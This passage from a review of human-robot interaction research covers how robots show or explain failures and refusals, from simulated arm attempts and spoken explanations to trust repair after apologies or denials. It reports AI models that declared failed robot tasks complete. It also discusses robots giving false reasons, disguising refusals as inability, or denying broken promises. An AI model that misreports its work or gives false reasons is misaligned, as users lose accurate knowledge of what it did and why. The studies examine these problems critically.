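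They also tried three versions of the distance d between an actual movement v₁ and a target movement v₂, which are at an angle θ to each other. The squared distance, ‖v₁ − v₂‖², is smallest when the movements have the same direction and length. The negative dot product, −‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖ cos θ, also rewards longer movements, which are easier to notice. The third version, −‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖ (cos θ)^k, rewards length too, but the reward falls faster as the direction moves away from the target. A movement 45 degrees off target gets 71% of the reward for an equally long movement in the right direction under the dot product, and 35% under the third version with k = 3.

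Only the hand-imitation measure with the third distance worked well for both a heavy cup and an immovable shelf. The other two distances produced a push that barely moved and a lift in which the elbow twisted towards the centre. With the joint measure, the robot's elbow moved down when it should have suggested lifting. With the body-point measure, the robot swung to the left when it should have suggested pushing, because a successful push would straighten the arm and bring the elbow inwards. The elbow's normal direction of movement can therefore be a poor clue to the task. The hand's intended direction is a better clue, and hand imitation transfers it to parts of the body that can still move.

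Kwon and colleagues then used the selected combination for three more tasks: opening a locked cabinet, turning a locked door handle and pushing a shelf sideways. They had selected it through their own comparison of the simulated movements, so there is no evidence on how viewers would have understood the rejected ones.

In the cup task, the robot reaches for the cup and grasps it, but the cup is too heavy to lift. Its hand should have moved straight up, so the software searches for a path that moves other parts of the body up instead. If the arm has enough joints, the elbow can rise while the gripper stays on the cup. The robot then lowers its elbow and repeats the movement. The calculation takes about half a second if the robot's base stays still and a few seconds if the base moves, so a robot could do it in the middle of a task.

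### What viewers understood

The researchers ran two preliminary studies with 60 people each to choose details of the movement, such as its speed and number of repetitions. They told participants what the robot was trying to do and why it failed, then asked which version expressed this best. Most participants (58%) ranked a fast attempt with a slower rewind first. Participants rated the cause of the failure as clearer with three repetitions (3.1 out of 5) than with one (2.3).

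In the main study, 120 people watched videos of one of the five tasks. Half saw the computed attempts. The others saw a robot that repeated its failure by backing away from the point where it got stuck and returning to it three times. Participants then rated possible goals and causes from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings that Huang reports for the correct answers.

| Task | Goal, attempt | Goal, repeated failure | Cause, attempt | Cause, repeated failure |
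|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a heavy cup | 4.9 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Open a locked cabinet | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Turn a locked door handle | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Push an immovable shelf | 4.3 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Push a shelf sideways | 4.9 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Average | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2.9 |

Overall, seeing the attempts significantly improved participants' recognition of both the goal and the cause. Of those who saw attempts, 95% ranked the correct goal first, compared with 60% of the others. Among five possible causes, the correct one had an average rank of 1.98 with attempts and 3.02 without. Participants who saw attempts also described the goal and the cause correctly more often in their own words.

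Attempts made the goal much clearer in the pushing tasks, where a hand resting on a shelf could mean many things. They hardly clarified the goal of the cup task, since reaching for a cup already suggests lifting it. The reason the robot failed to lift the cup remained unclear, with a rating of 2.5 even after an attempt. This may be partly because the movement fits equally well with another option, that the robot was not strong enough. Kwon and colleagues had expected this and did not design the method to distinguish a heavy cup from a weak arm. Only 12 people saw each version of each task, so the results for single tasks are tentative.

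Participants then saw the other kind of movement too and compared the two robots.

| Statement (1 to 5) | Attempt | Repeated failure |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's motion made me want to help it | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| The robot is trustworthy | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| The robot is a good teammate | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| I would be willing to collaborate with it | 3.9 | 2.7 |

The comparison may have exaggerated these differences. Participants gave the repeated-failure robot only 1.7 for how easy it was to tell its goal, although those who had seen only that robot had rated the correct goal at 4.0. Both robots failed at the same tasks, so the attempt raised trust without any gain in ability. Neither robot simply stopped, so the study doesn't measure how much better an attempt is than stopping.

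### Later experiments with simpler movements

Later experiments on robots that can't complete a task have used simpler arm movements than these computed attempts, with less encouraging results. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) describes an online experiment in which a robot failed to hand over a cup that was slightly out of its reach, though participants didn't know this. Depending on the version, the robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and repeatedly moved its arm towards it, with or without a head shake. Participants found the purpose of the arm movement unclear and wanted an explanation in every version.

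Ngo (2024), in *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation*, had 24 people watch a robot in person as it failed to pick up blocks. A block was out of reach, was too large, slipped from the gripper, or wasn't there because the robot had misperceived it. When the robot looked at the block, adding an arm gesture did not significantly change how unexpected people found its behaviour. Participants agreed that it was important for a robot to signal failure through movement, but they preferred it to announce the failure out loud. The study was small, and for most failures the arm gesture was another grasp, much like the repeated failures that Kwon and colleagues used for comparison.

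A robot may also be physically capable of a task but unsure what it is seeing. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (Bector, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this uncertainty from incapability and presents arm movements designed to express it. The movements differ in how far the arm commits to its goal and how much of its motion goes into checking its surroundings. For example, an arm that approaches while looking around expresses curiosity, and one that wavers between approach and retreat expresses hesitance. When people watched videos of the movements, their most common answer for each was the intended state. But an owner could easily take a hesitant arm for a reluctant one, and recognising hesitance doesn't tell them what the robot is unsure about.

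### Causes that movement can't show

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't express failures of grasping or perception, because it assumes that the hand has got stuck on the way to a known position. The software must also diagnose the problem correctly. If a faulty sensor wrongly indicates that a light cup won't move, the robot will act as if the cup were heavy.

Some reasons for not doing a task have no obvious movement to express them. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether robots decline instructions they can't carry out, includes a request for "the warm cup" when the camera can't detect temperature. Another instruction is to put a book on a shelf while keeping it on the table. An arm that strained towards the shelf would express the wrong problem. A low battery has no obvious movement either. *How can a robot signal its incapability to perform a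 certain task* (Lohan, Deshmukh and Aylett, 2014) studied an office robot called Alex that had to recharge during the working day and couldn't do tasks that involved moving while it charged. The study used words instead of movement, and found that more polite phrasing changed how people saw the robot.

Repeating a failed attempt can make a robot look foolish, since a person who finds a door locked usually looks for the key instead of pulling three more times. Three repetitions helped viewers of short videos, but people who live with a robot may see the same display every day. Batra and colleagues found that repeated failures turned users' uncertainty into irritation, although those were separate failures, not repeated attempts within one. A single attempt followed by a reaction like the one Takayama and colleagues animated might avoid this, but none of these experiments tested the combination.

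A missing permission is the hardest cause to show through movement. In the main study by Kwon and colleagues, one of the incorrect causes was that the robot was waiting for permission, and the robot's attempts lowered the average rating of the incorrect causes. This helps when the cup really is too heavy, but if a rule had stopped the robot, the same movement would mislead people.

An attempt can mislead because visible effort normally suggests willingness. When a robot raises its elbow to show that it can't lift a cup, the movement doesn't help with the lifting, and the software chooses it only after detecting the failure. The display is accurate if the obstacle is real, but a manufacturer could program the same display for tasks that its robot declines for other reasons. An owner who didn't know this would wrongly take the movement as evidence that the robot was willing. The list of causes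 in Kwon and colleagues' study didn't include unwillingness, so the results don't show how often people who see an attempt rule out unwillingness.

A robot that holds back because of a rule would need a movement that doesn't look like an attempt. A headshake could be misread, since participants in the experiment with the out-of-reach cup took it for disobedience. In *Do Robots Need Body Language*, Cohen, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) designed a study of how people react when a robot's movements conflict with its more explicit signals. Such a conflict would arise if a robot strained toward a cup while a message on its screen cited a safety rule.

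## Robots that say why they failed or why they will not obey

A robot can use speech to explain causes that it can't act out with its arm, such as a broken camera or a household rule. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, programmed a robot that could tell people what went wrong ("I can't carry the object"), why ("because it is too heavy for my arm"), and what they could do about it ("Carry it for me").

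If a robot says only what went wrong, every cause remains possible, because "can't" is ambiguous. If it gives a reason, that identifies one cause. A request for help may get the job done without telling the listener the cause.

### Which account helps people fix a fault

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested what an explanation should contain if people with no training in robotics are to help. Seventy people saw clips of a simulated robot moving objects, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Each person first diagnosed six failures without any explanation, then twelve more. For those twelve, one group again got no explanation, and the other four each got a different kind:

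- the failed step ("Robot could not find the object")
- the failed step and the reason ("because the object is hidden from view")
- the failed step and the last step that had worked
- all of these together

People who received a reason for the failure improved more at identifying the cause than people who received no explanation or learned only which step failed. They also improved more at choosing the right remedy than people who received no explanation. The fullest explanation helped most overall, especially with internal faults that a viewer can't see, such as a controller error. Naming only the failed step was not reliably better than giving no explanation. However, each group had only 13 to 15 people, and nobody had to help a real robot.

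In a study by Khanna and colleagues, 55 participants worked with Baxter, a large two-armed robot, to put household objects on a shelf over four rounds. The robot failed with nine of the 16 objects, shaking its head each time, and participants had to help it. Its short explanations gave the failed step and a brief request for help. Medium ones added the reason for the failure, and long ones also gave the last successful step and a more specific request.

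When an object didn't fit in the gripper, nearly everyone handed it over whatever the robot said. The explanation mattered most when the object belonged on a part of the shelf that the robot couldn't reach. In the first round, 18% of people given the short explanation put it in the right place, compared with 61% of those given the long one. Khanna and colleagues suggest that many of the others understood that the robot couldn't place the object but put it on the wrong shelf.

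That result may be due more to the request than to the reason. The short version ended with "Place it for me", while the long one asked for "the shelf location that is out of my reach". The experiment changed the reason and the request together, so it can't show whether the result came from understanding the cause or from getting a better instruction.

Giving a reason didn't always help. When an object was too heavy for the robot to carry, 82% of people succeeded in the first round with the short explanation, 55% with the medium one and 97% with the long one. Khanna and colleagues conclude that extra information can hinder people, but the drop from 82% to 55% amounts to three people out of 11, and everyone in the medium group succeeded in the later rounds.

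The researchers also tried shortening the explanations from round to round, which would spare people from hearing the same speech every day. They judged that people did about as well this way as with long explanations throughout, but the results for the unreachable shelf only weakly support this. In the third round, 73% of people who still got the long explanation succeeded, compared with 18% and 36% in the two groups with shortened explanations.

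### Before or after the failure

A robot can also warn people that it is about to fail. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, showed 186 people videos of a robot trying to fetch a screw and put it in a tray while an experimenter interfered. Each person saw three failures and heard a different explanation for each. For one, the robot said only "I could not complete my task." After another, it named the step that had gone wrong. For the third, its software continuously checked the assumptions behind the task, and the robot reported a violated assumption before attempting the step.

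The table shows how many people then picked the true cause from a list.

| What happened | Bare statement | Failed step, afterwards | Violated assumption, in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| The experimenter moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

People also trusted the robot more when it gave the early account (4.47 out of 7, compared with 4.08 for the later one and 3.66 for the bare statement), although it failed in every video. But only the early account gave the underlying cause, so the experiment can't show that the early warning itself helped.

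A true explanation can mislead, as it did with the empty bin. The later account came from a template that produced sentences like "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw." Of the people who heard this kind of account, 52% wrongly concluded that the bin held screws the robot had failed to detect, compared with 5% of those who heard the bare statement. The clause after "because" described another failed step, and many listeners took it for a defect in the robot when the problem was that the bin was empty.

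In Ngo's block-picking experiment, 79% of the 24 participants wanted an explanation whenever something unexpected happened, and only one wanted it beforehand. This does not necessarily conflict with LeMasurier and colleagues' result, because their robot gave its early explanation as soon as it noticed a problem, often just after the experimenter had caused it.

Ngo compared speech with a look at the block, an arm gesture and an image projected on the table, such as a red arc marking the arm's reach. Participants rated speech closest to how a person should explain the same failure, by more than two points on a seven-point scale. The image did no better than the gestures, and a few people didn't understand it.

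The robot's spoken explanations varied in quality. "My arm cannot reach the block" gives a cause, but "I was unable to grasp the block" only repeats what the person has just seen. When the robot reached for a block that wasn't there, it said its camera was not working, but the staged fault was that it had perceived a block in an empty spot. A listener who believed the robot might clean the lens or replace the camera.

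### Explanations written by language models

Engineers write templates in advance, so a template covers only the failures they foresaw. A program that generates its own sentences can cover more, but it can also be wrong. Das and colleagues trained a small neural network on explanations of failures in the simulated kitchen and tested it in a simulated office, where it gave the right explanation 82% of the time. In a second study with 41 people, its sentences helped about as much as handwritten ones. The network had trouble telling an object that was too far away from one that was too close to others. Those mistakes matter because the two problems need different fixes: a person would push the first object towards the robot and clear a space around the second.

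Later systems use general language models. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) staged 20 situations with a household robot in a studio apartment, such as a blocked path or a plan with a missing step. They varied the instructions and asked questions ranging from "What happened?" to "Why didn't you bring it?" Three of the researchers judged each system's 180 answers without knowing which system had produced them. An answer counted as accurate only if it gave the true cause and contained nothing false.

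A single language model that read all the robot's logs gave accurate explanations 66% of the time. A system that first picked out the relevant part of the robot, such as navigation, and then used an explanation method designed for that part reached 93%. A version that consulted every part and merged the answers reached only 67%, mainly because it added false causes to true ones. In one case, the robot couldn't drive because it was plugged into its charger, and the merged explanation included both this cause and a faulty plan that didn't exist.

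The models in this experiment were small enough to run on a gaming computer, so larger ones might do better. But accuracy also depends on what is being explained. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) reports that a system correctly explained every failure to locate an object, but only 79% of errors in the robot's record of the state of the world. Its suggestions for what to do next were right 78% of the time. Neither this study nor Love and colleagues' tested the explanations on users.

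A robot can't explain a failure that it hasn't noticed. In *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), leading AI models controlled a robot arm through 1,800 attempts at various tasks and failed in 1,400 of them. In 681 of the failures the model gave up, and in 287 it declared the task done, so a person relying on its report would not have known it had failed. The models' explanations of their failures gave the researchers useful hypotheses but were not always accurate.

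Judging from camera images whether a robot has succeeded is difficult. *MotorMind* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a robot had completed a step. The best, GPT-6 Astra, was right 82.5% of the time but took nearly nine seconds per question, while the faster models scored between 59% and 65%. A model's explanation can also contradict its verdict. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which a model described a successful delivery in its reasoning but answered that the robot had failed.

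### Choosing a request for help

A robot that knows the remedy can ask for it directly. Tellex and colleagues, in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, developed a method that chooses the wording by predicting how the listener will understand it. Software that interprets language normally starts with a sentence and works out which action the speaker wants. Their method runs this in reverse. It starts with the action the robot needs, considers possible sentences, and picks the one with the highest value of

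P(listener understands the needed action | sentence, surroundings)

Suppose a robot assembling a table needs a white leg that is lying on a black table. Another white leg is on the floor, next to a black one. "Help me" could mean almost anything. "Hand me the white leg" could mean either white leg, so a listener would choose the right one about half the time. "Hand me the white leg that is on the black table" identifies the right leg. If the second white leg weren't there, "Hand me the white leg" would work just as well, so the best wording depends on what else the listener can see.

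This method builds the Bayesian observer from the formal model into the robot's software. It requires the robot to have already identified the correct remedy, as Das and colleagues point out when they describe related work by the same group. If the robot detects only that its gripper is empty, it has nothing specific to request.

A request for help also gives a clue to why the robot stopped. A robot that asks for a table leg seems to want to finish the table, which is evidence that it didn't stop because it was unwilling. The clue is indirect, since the request doesn't mention the robot's goals or abilities, and it is weak if the robot asks for help by default whenever a task stops.

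A robot can combine a reason with a request. In the user study for *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm named the feature of the task it was unsure about and then asked the person to demonstrate. The researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature, so the study tests how useful a correct explanation is. A real robot would sometimes name the wrong feature.

### Five checks on an order

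In all these experiments, the robot was trying to do the task. A robot that refuses an order may have to explain something different, such as a rule or the person's lack of authority. Briggs and Scheutz designed a robot that runs five checks before accepting an order, and each check can produce its own explanation. The replies below illustrate what such a design would allow a household robot to say when told, "Take this cup to the kitchen."

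| Check | What the software finds | Reply | What the person could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: does it know how? | It has no procedure for carrying cups | "I don't know how to carry a cup." | Teach it |
| Capacity: is it physically able? | Its gripper is broken | "I can't hold the cup because my gripper is broken." | Carry the cup |
| Priority and timing: can it do this now? | It is delivering medicine | "I can't do that until I have delivered the medicine." | Wait |
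| Role and obligation: must it obey this person? | The speaker is a visitor | "I only take orders from the people who live here." | Ask a resident |
| Permissibility: would the act break a norm? | The cup contains bleach, and a small child is alone in the kitchen | "I shouldn't take bleach into a room where a child is alone." | Empty the cup |

The useful response differs in every row. The knowledge and capacity checks detect inability, the timing check detects a temporary obstacle, and the role check detects an outside constraint. A failed permissibility check could look like either an outside constraint or unwillingness, unless the robot says who made the rule.

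The five checks don't detect misunderstanding, because they begin after the software has interpreted the order. If it mistakes "cup" for "cat", it will check whether the robot can take the cat to the kitchen. A full reply helps here too, because a person who is told "I don't know how to carry a cat" instead of "Sorry, I can't do that" can spot the mistake.

Giving a reason also lets the person resolve the problem. When Briggs and Scheutz's robot refused to go past the edge of its support, the operator promised to catch it, which removed the reason for refusing. In another exchange, the robot refused to turn off its obstacle detection because the speaker lacked the authority. These were demonstrations of the software, so they don't show how ordinary listeners would interpret the replies.

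A robot may not follow one person's order because it conflicts with someone else's. *REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024) describes a user who tells a robot to put groceries on the kitchen counter. Another member of the household has already asked the robot to keep the counter clear, so it puts the groceries elsewhere. The user sees only that they are in the wrong place and asks why. Without an explanation, the robot seems to have made a mistake or disobeyed, though it is following the other person's request.

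### How firmly to refuse

A robot can give the same reason mildly or harshly. "I'd rather not, if that's all right" and "That is wrong, and you shouldn't have asked" both decline an order, but only the second rebukes the person who gave it. In politeness theory, a branch of linguistics, such a rebuke is a threat to the person's *face*, their wish to be respected and to act freely.

Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue in *Tact in Noncompliance* that a robot's refusal should threaten the person's face, or public self-image, in proportion to how bad the order is. In their experiment, people thought a robot inappropriately polite, direct or harsh when its wording didn't match the order, and such mismatches could make it less likeable. A robot should therefore judge how serious a request is before choosing its tone, rather than always refusing gently or always scolding.

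Tact can conflict with accuracy, however. A robot can easily soften a refusal by presenting it as inability, since "I'm afraid I can't" blames nobody. If it says this when asked to read out a neighbour's letters, it spares the person's feelings but suggests that it lacks the skill, and the person may look for a robot that can read handwriting. "I won't read other people's letters, but I can read yours" is still polite and gives the real reason.

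A robot can also signal willingness by accident. In *Language-Capable Robots May Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019), Jackson and Williams studied robots that respond to an ambiguous order by asking which of two things the speaker meant. When the order is immoral, the question suggests that the robot would obey once it knew the answer. In an experiment, they found that such questions can misrepresent the robot's moral intentions and weaken people's sense that the act is wrong. Of the five checks, the robot should therefore do the one for permissibility before it asks for clarification.

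### Whether listeners change their minds about the cause

When a robot fails or refuses, the reason it gives should help the person act, and it should correct any wrong guess about the cause. Stange and Kopp, in *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation*, warn that people who can't follow a robot's decisions may suspect an error or, worse, "intentionally non-cooperative" behaviour. Experiments on spoken explanations rarely check whether an explanation removes that suspicion. Khanna and colleagues measured whether people's help succeeded and how satisfied they were, and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between short and long explanations even where success did. Ngo measured how unexpected and human-like the behaviour seemed, and Jackson and colleagues measured how appropriate and likeable it seemed.

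LeMasurier and colleagues came closest to measuring a change of mind by asking viewers whether the explanation had changed their initial understanding of the failure. Average agreement was 2.28 out of 7 for the bare statement, 3.87 for the failed step and 4.53 for the violated assumption. But these ratings don't show what viewers believed before or after the explanation. When asked about the cause, viewers could choose only "not sure" or a physical cause, such as an empty bin or a caddy out of reach, so anyone who thought the robot had refused couldn't say so.

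A better experiment would have people rate how likely inability, misunderstanding, unwillingness and outside constraint are, both before and after hearing the robot's reason. It should include orders that the robot visibly could carry out. For example, if a robot says "I can't lift that one" just after lifting another cup, listeners must weigh its words against what they saw. The experiment should also include false reasons, such as blaming a broken gripper when the robot's maker had forbidden the task, to test whether people believe them.

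## Trust after failures of competence and of integrity

Research on trust between people suggests that trust in someone's competence and trust in their integrity need different kinds of repair. Several experiments have tested whether the same is true of trust in machines.

### One tax return, two accusations

Kim and colleagues asked 200 students to play a manager who is hiring a senior tax accountant. Each student watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter tells the applicant that staff at her former employer had accused her of filing a return that understated a client's income. They said she hadn't known the tax rules well enough in half of the versions, and that she had done it on purpose in the other half. The applicant either took responsibility, apologised and said that it wouldn't happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

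A second experiment, with 444 students, added a memo saying that the state accountancy board had ruled her guilty or innocent. The table gives the average rating of her integrity, from 1 to 7.

| Accusation and response | No ruling | Ruling: guilty | Ruling: innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules, apologised | 5.32 | 4.60 | 5.34 |
| Didn't know the rules, denied it | 4.27 | 2.62 | 5.07 |
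| Did it on purpose, apologised | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.39 |
| Did it on purpose, denied it | 4.39 | 2.72 | 5.30 |

Without a ruling, an apology worked better for ignorance and a denial worked better for fraud. The students' willingness to hire her followed the same pattern. The apology for ignorance made her look more honest but did almost nothing for her perceived competence, which averaged 4.56 after an apology and 4.46 after a denial.

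Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by how people interpret a single act. People see one success as strong evidence of skill, because an unskilled person can't produce excellent work, but one failure as weak evidence against it, because a skilled person can have a bad day. One dishonest act is stronger evidence about character than one honest act, since dishonest people often behave honestly but an honest person doesn't embezzle.

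An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a skilled accountant gets a hard return right 60% of the time and an unskilled one 5% of the time. A correct return multiplies the odds that the accountant is skilled by 12, while an error multiplies the odds that the accountant is unskilled by only 2.4. Now suppose an honest accountant falsifies 1% of returns and a dishonest one 30%. One falsified return multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 30, but one honest return multiplies the odds of honesty by only 1.4.

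An apology confirms that the act took place and signals that it won't happen again. Admitting an error does little damage, and the prospect of later success is valuable, whereas admitting a fraud is very damaging and later honesty would prove little. A denial leaves some doubt about whether the act took place, which helps most when the act would be damning.

Falsely denying a failure is risky. When the board found that an applicant had made an error she had denied, she scored 2.62 for integrity, about the same as an applicant guilty of fraud, because her lie had turned a competence failure into an integrity failure.

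*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two laboratory studies in which declining to comment was a poor response to accusations about either competence or integrity, because it neither disputes guilt nor promises improvement.

### A robot that broke its promise

In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) had 82 people play ten rounds of a tablet shooting game against Echo, a NAO robot. Before the third round, Echo promised not to use a power-up that freezes the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. It then used the power-up and said either "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" or "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, it either apologised or denied pushing the button.

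In the next round, the players received a power-up and could freeze Echo in return, though freezing it earned them an average of 58 points, compared with 90 for the other power-up on offer. After the game, players rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted Echo and how strongly they agreed that it had lied to them.

| What Echo said | Froze Echo in the next round | Trust in Echo | "Echo lied to me" |
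|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong button", then an apology | 14% | 3.54 | 5.05 |
| "Wrong button", then a denial | 29% | 2.73 | 5.7 |
| Gloated, then apologised | 30% | 2.88 | 6.50 |
| Gloated, then denied it | 60% | 3.2 | 5.05 |

The figures with one decimal place are derived from the other averages that Sebo and colleagues report.

The trust ratings lean the same way as the human results. An apology did better than a denial after the supposed accident. After the gloating, a denial did slightly better than an apology, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

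Echo behaved the same way in all four versions of the game, so only its words made the broken promise look like an accident or a betrayal. Players took revenge about half as often when Echo said it had hit the wrong button as when it gloated (21% against 45%). The players most convinced that Echo had lied were those who heard it gloat and then apologise, perhaps because that apology included the admission "I promised I wouldn't, and I did." Sebo and colleagues therefore warn designers against robots that disguise an integrity failure as a slip.

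A lie is harder to explain as an accident than a broken promise is. *Lying About Lying* (Rogers, Webber and Howard, 2023) examines ways to repair trust after a robot has deceived someone in a high-stakes situation.

### When the failure is only technical

Most robot failures involve neither promises nor lies. Zhang (2021), in *Sorry, It Was My Fault*, showed 291 students videos in which a NAO robot acted as a healthcare assistant and was asked about a prescription. In 12 of the 13 versions, the robot gave a wrong but relevant answer, gave an irrelevant answer, or didn't respond. It then apologised and blamed itself, apologised and blamed something else, denied the mistake, or made no attempt at repair. The other version had no failure. Each student saw three versions, which produced 743 usable sets of ratings.

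Denial was the worst response, with trust in the robot's integrity averaging 4.25 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.64 when the robot did not try to repair trust. The average was 4.71 when the robot apologized and blamed itself and 4.53 when it apologized and blamed something else, but the difference between the two apologies is not reliable. By contrast, Kim's group found in 2006 that for trust between people, it is better to blame oneself than circumstances after a competence failure.

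The type of failure did not significantly affect which response worked best. Zhang concludes that people see a robot's technical failures as failures of competence, since apologies outperformed denials. This assumes that the rule for humans, that apologies work better than denials after failures of competence but not of integrity, also holds for robots. The experiment could not test that assumption because it included no deliberate wrongdoing, and apologies might outperform denials after every kind of robot failure.

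Zhang also measured what viewers thought had caused the failure. There was no measurable sign that apologies made the cause seem temporary or that denials shifted it outside the robot, as theory predicts they should. Viewers who thought the cause was temporary trusted the robot's competence more, but this explained only about 8% of the variation in their trust. A robot's words can therefore affect trust without detectably changing what people think caused a failure.

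The wrong but relevant answer damaged trust in the robot's integrity most. That trust averaged 4.35 across all responses, compared with 4.71 when the robot didn't answer. Zhang suggests that a partly correct answer is harder to recognise as wrong and may look more like an attempt to deceive. If so, an error in content can raise more doubt about a robot's honesty than an obvious breakdown does.

### Repeated failures and broken promises

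In *Do You Still Trust Me?*, Esterwood and Robert (2021) tested ways for a robot to repair trust after making mistakes in a virtual warehouse. According to the University of Michigan, 164 people checked the work of a robot that loaded boxes and was set up to pick some wrong ones. It then apologised ("I'm sorry I got the wrong box"), denied the error ("I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong"), explained the error, or promised to do better.

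The robot looked either human-like or mechanical. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), which reviews this series of studies, reports that when the robot apologised, denied the error or made a promise, people rated its integrity lower if it looked human-like. This fits Ayaz and colleagues' view that people judge an expressive robot as they would a person.

In their next study, *Having the Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert took 100 people through three robot errors, each followed by an attempt to repair trust. People's general attitude towards robots affected how well the repairs worked, especially after the second error and for promises. The University of Michigan reports that in another experiment, with 240 people, no apology, denial, explanation or promise had fully restored trust after three errors and three repairs.

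Picking the wrong box is a competence failure, yet the repeated errors also did lasting damage to the robot's perceived integrity. One possible reason is that a robot that promises to do better and then picks another wrong box has broken its word. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that trust falls more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler attempts to repair trust. Esterwood advises that a robot should master a new task before it tries to win back trust.

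The three-error limit may not always hold, however. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that the errors may have come too quickly for trust to recover in between. Real improvement also does more to restore trust than words do. People who watched Violette and colleagues' robot arm bet on it again after two successes.

### Trust ratings and reliance

Reliance means acting on a machine's advice or giving it work to do. Freezing Echo's spaceship punishes the robot but is weak evidence of how much a player relies on it, since a player could take revenge on a robot and still follow its advice.

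van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf (2021), in *I think you are doing a bad job!*, measured both trust and reliance. Each of 60 students formed a team with Pepper, whose replies a hidden operator controlled, and took turns with it at counting objects in pictures. The team always came sixth, and a screen showed which partner had scored worse. Pepper then said either "I think I am doing a bad job" or "I think you are doing a bad job", and the scores either supported or contradicted this. In a second round, the partners judged whether pictures contained more black or more white. Pepper disagreed with the student on four of the five pictures, and the researchers counted how often the student switched to its answer.

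Students rated the robot that blamed itself as more trustworthy and friendlier, and were more willing to work with it again. But they didn't trust its reliability significantly more or follow its answers significantly more often, though the differences were in that direction. Some said afterwards that they thought Pepper had sensors for counting objects or comparing colours, so they could dislike being blamed and still accept its answers.

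Whether the blame was accurate made no significant difference to any of the trust measures. This gives manufacturers an incentive to build robots that always blame themselves, which would mislead users about who made the mistake. But the study had only 15 students in each version and may have missed small effects. Its measure of reliance was also imperfect, because some students said they had tried to balance Pepper's answers with their own.

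People can also keep relying on a robot after losing some of their belief in its ability. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot delivered items and gathered information, failed on purpose, and apologised with facial and audio expressions. The apology only partly restored people's belief in its reliability, yet 90% were willing to try again after one failure, and 63% after two. The same people may rely on a robot at first because they lose little by trying again, then stop as failures mount up.

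*When Robots Say No* describes a simulated emergency in which the timing of a robot's attempt to repair trust affected how many people followed it out of a building. At work, people aren't always free to choose whether to rely on a robot. According to the University of Michigan, Robert warns that employees who distrust a robot may work around it, which could lower their performance and even lead to them losing their jobs.

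### Why the human pattern holds only in part

One explanation is that people attribute little integrity to machines. Zhang argues that people see robots as having less agency than humans, so they may rarely regard a robot's failure as a moral one. This would explain why an apology that blamed something else did no harm. But Echo's players mostly agreed that it had lied to them, and other experiments also suggest that people attribute some integrity to robots. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports that a deliberate violation by a small robot significantly reduced people's moral trust in it but not their trust in its performance. The study had usable data from only 14 people, so it can't rule out an effect on performance trust. An abstract listed by CPS-VO, an online research library, reports that people's view of a robot's performance recovered after a violation, but their view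 of how it worked and what its purpose was did not.

Users of automated systems may also feel they are building trust with the designers, according to a 1997 suggestion cited by Zhang. If so, an apology from the robot comes from the wrong party, and a promise to improve is believable only if the company will update the software. None of these experiments asked people to rate the company separately or had it apologise.

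Beliefs about how machines work could weaken apologies too. People think machines are less able to change than humans, and they may find a machine's attempt to repair trust insincere because someone programmed it in advance. They also tend to expect near-perfect performance from automation, so one error counts against a machine more than it would against a person. This undermines Kim and colleagues' assumption that people excuse a single failure of competence.

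A simpler explanation, which applies to people as well as machines, is that denial helps when the accusation might be false. It helped the job applicant when the accusation was hearsay. People who have just watched a robot freeze their spaceship or give a wrong answer have no such doubt, so the better comparison is with the applicant after a guilty ruling. Her denial of fraud then left her perceived integrity about as low as an apology did, but reduced the students' willingness to hire her from 4.07 to 2.82. Similarly, denying its gloating gained Echo no reliable advantage in trust, and twice as many players took revenge. After an error, denial was worse than an apology on both measures, for the applicant and Echo alike.

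On this view, denial should help a machine only when people can't check what happened. An owner who comes home to a broken cup may believe a robot that says the cup fell before the robot touched it. If a camera recording shows the robot dropping the cup, the owner has reason to doubt both the robot's grip and its honesty.

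## Experiments on how a chatbot refuses

Because a chatbot's refusal is text, researchers can vary its wording and compare people's reactions. Three experiments since 2024 have done this, mostly measuring how people felt about the refusal rather than what they thought had caused it.

### Brief denials in 2024

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial, which it called *baseline*, *factual*, *diverting* and *opinionated*. The baseline turned down the request briefly and gave no reason. In one study the requests exceeded the model's technical limits, and in the other they conflicted with policies that restrict what it may say. People found the baseline more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally liked the diverting style.

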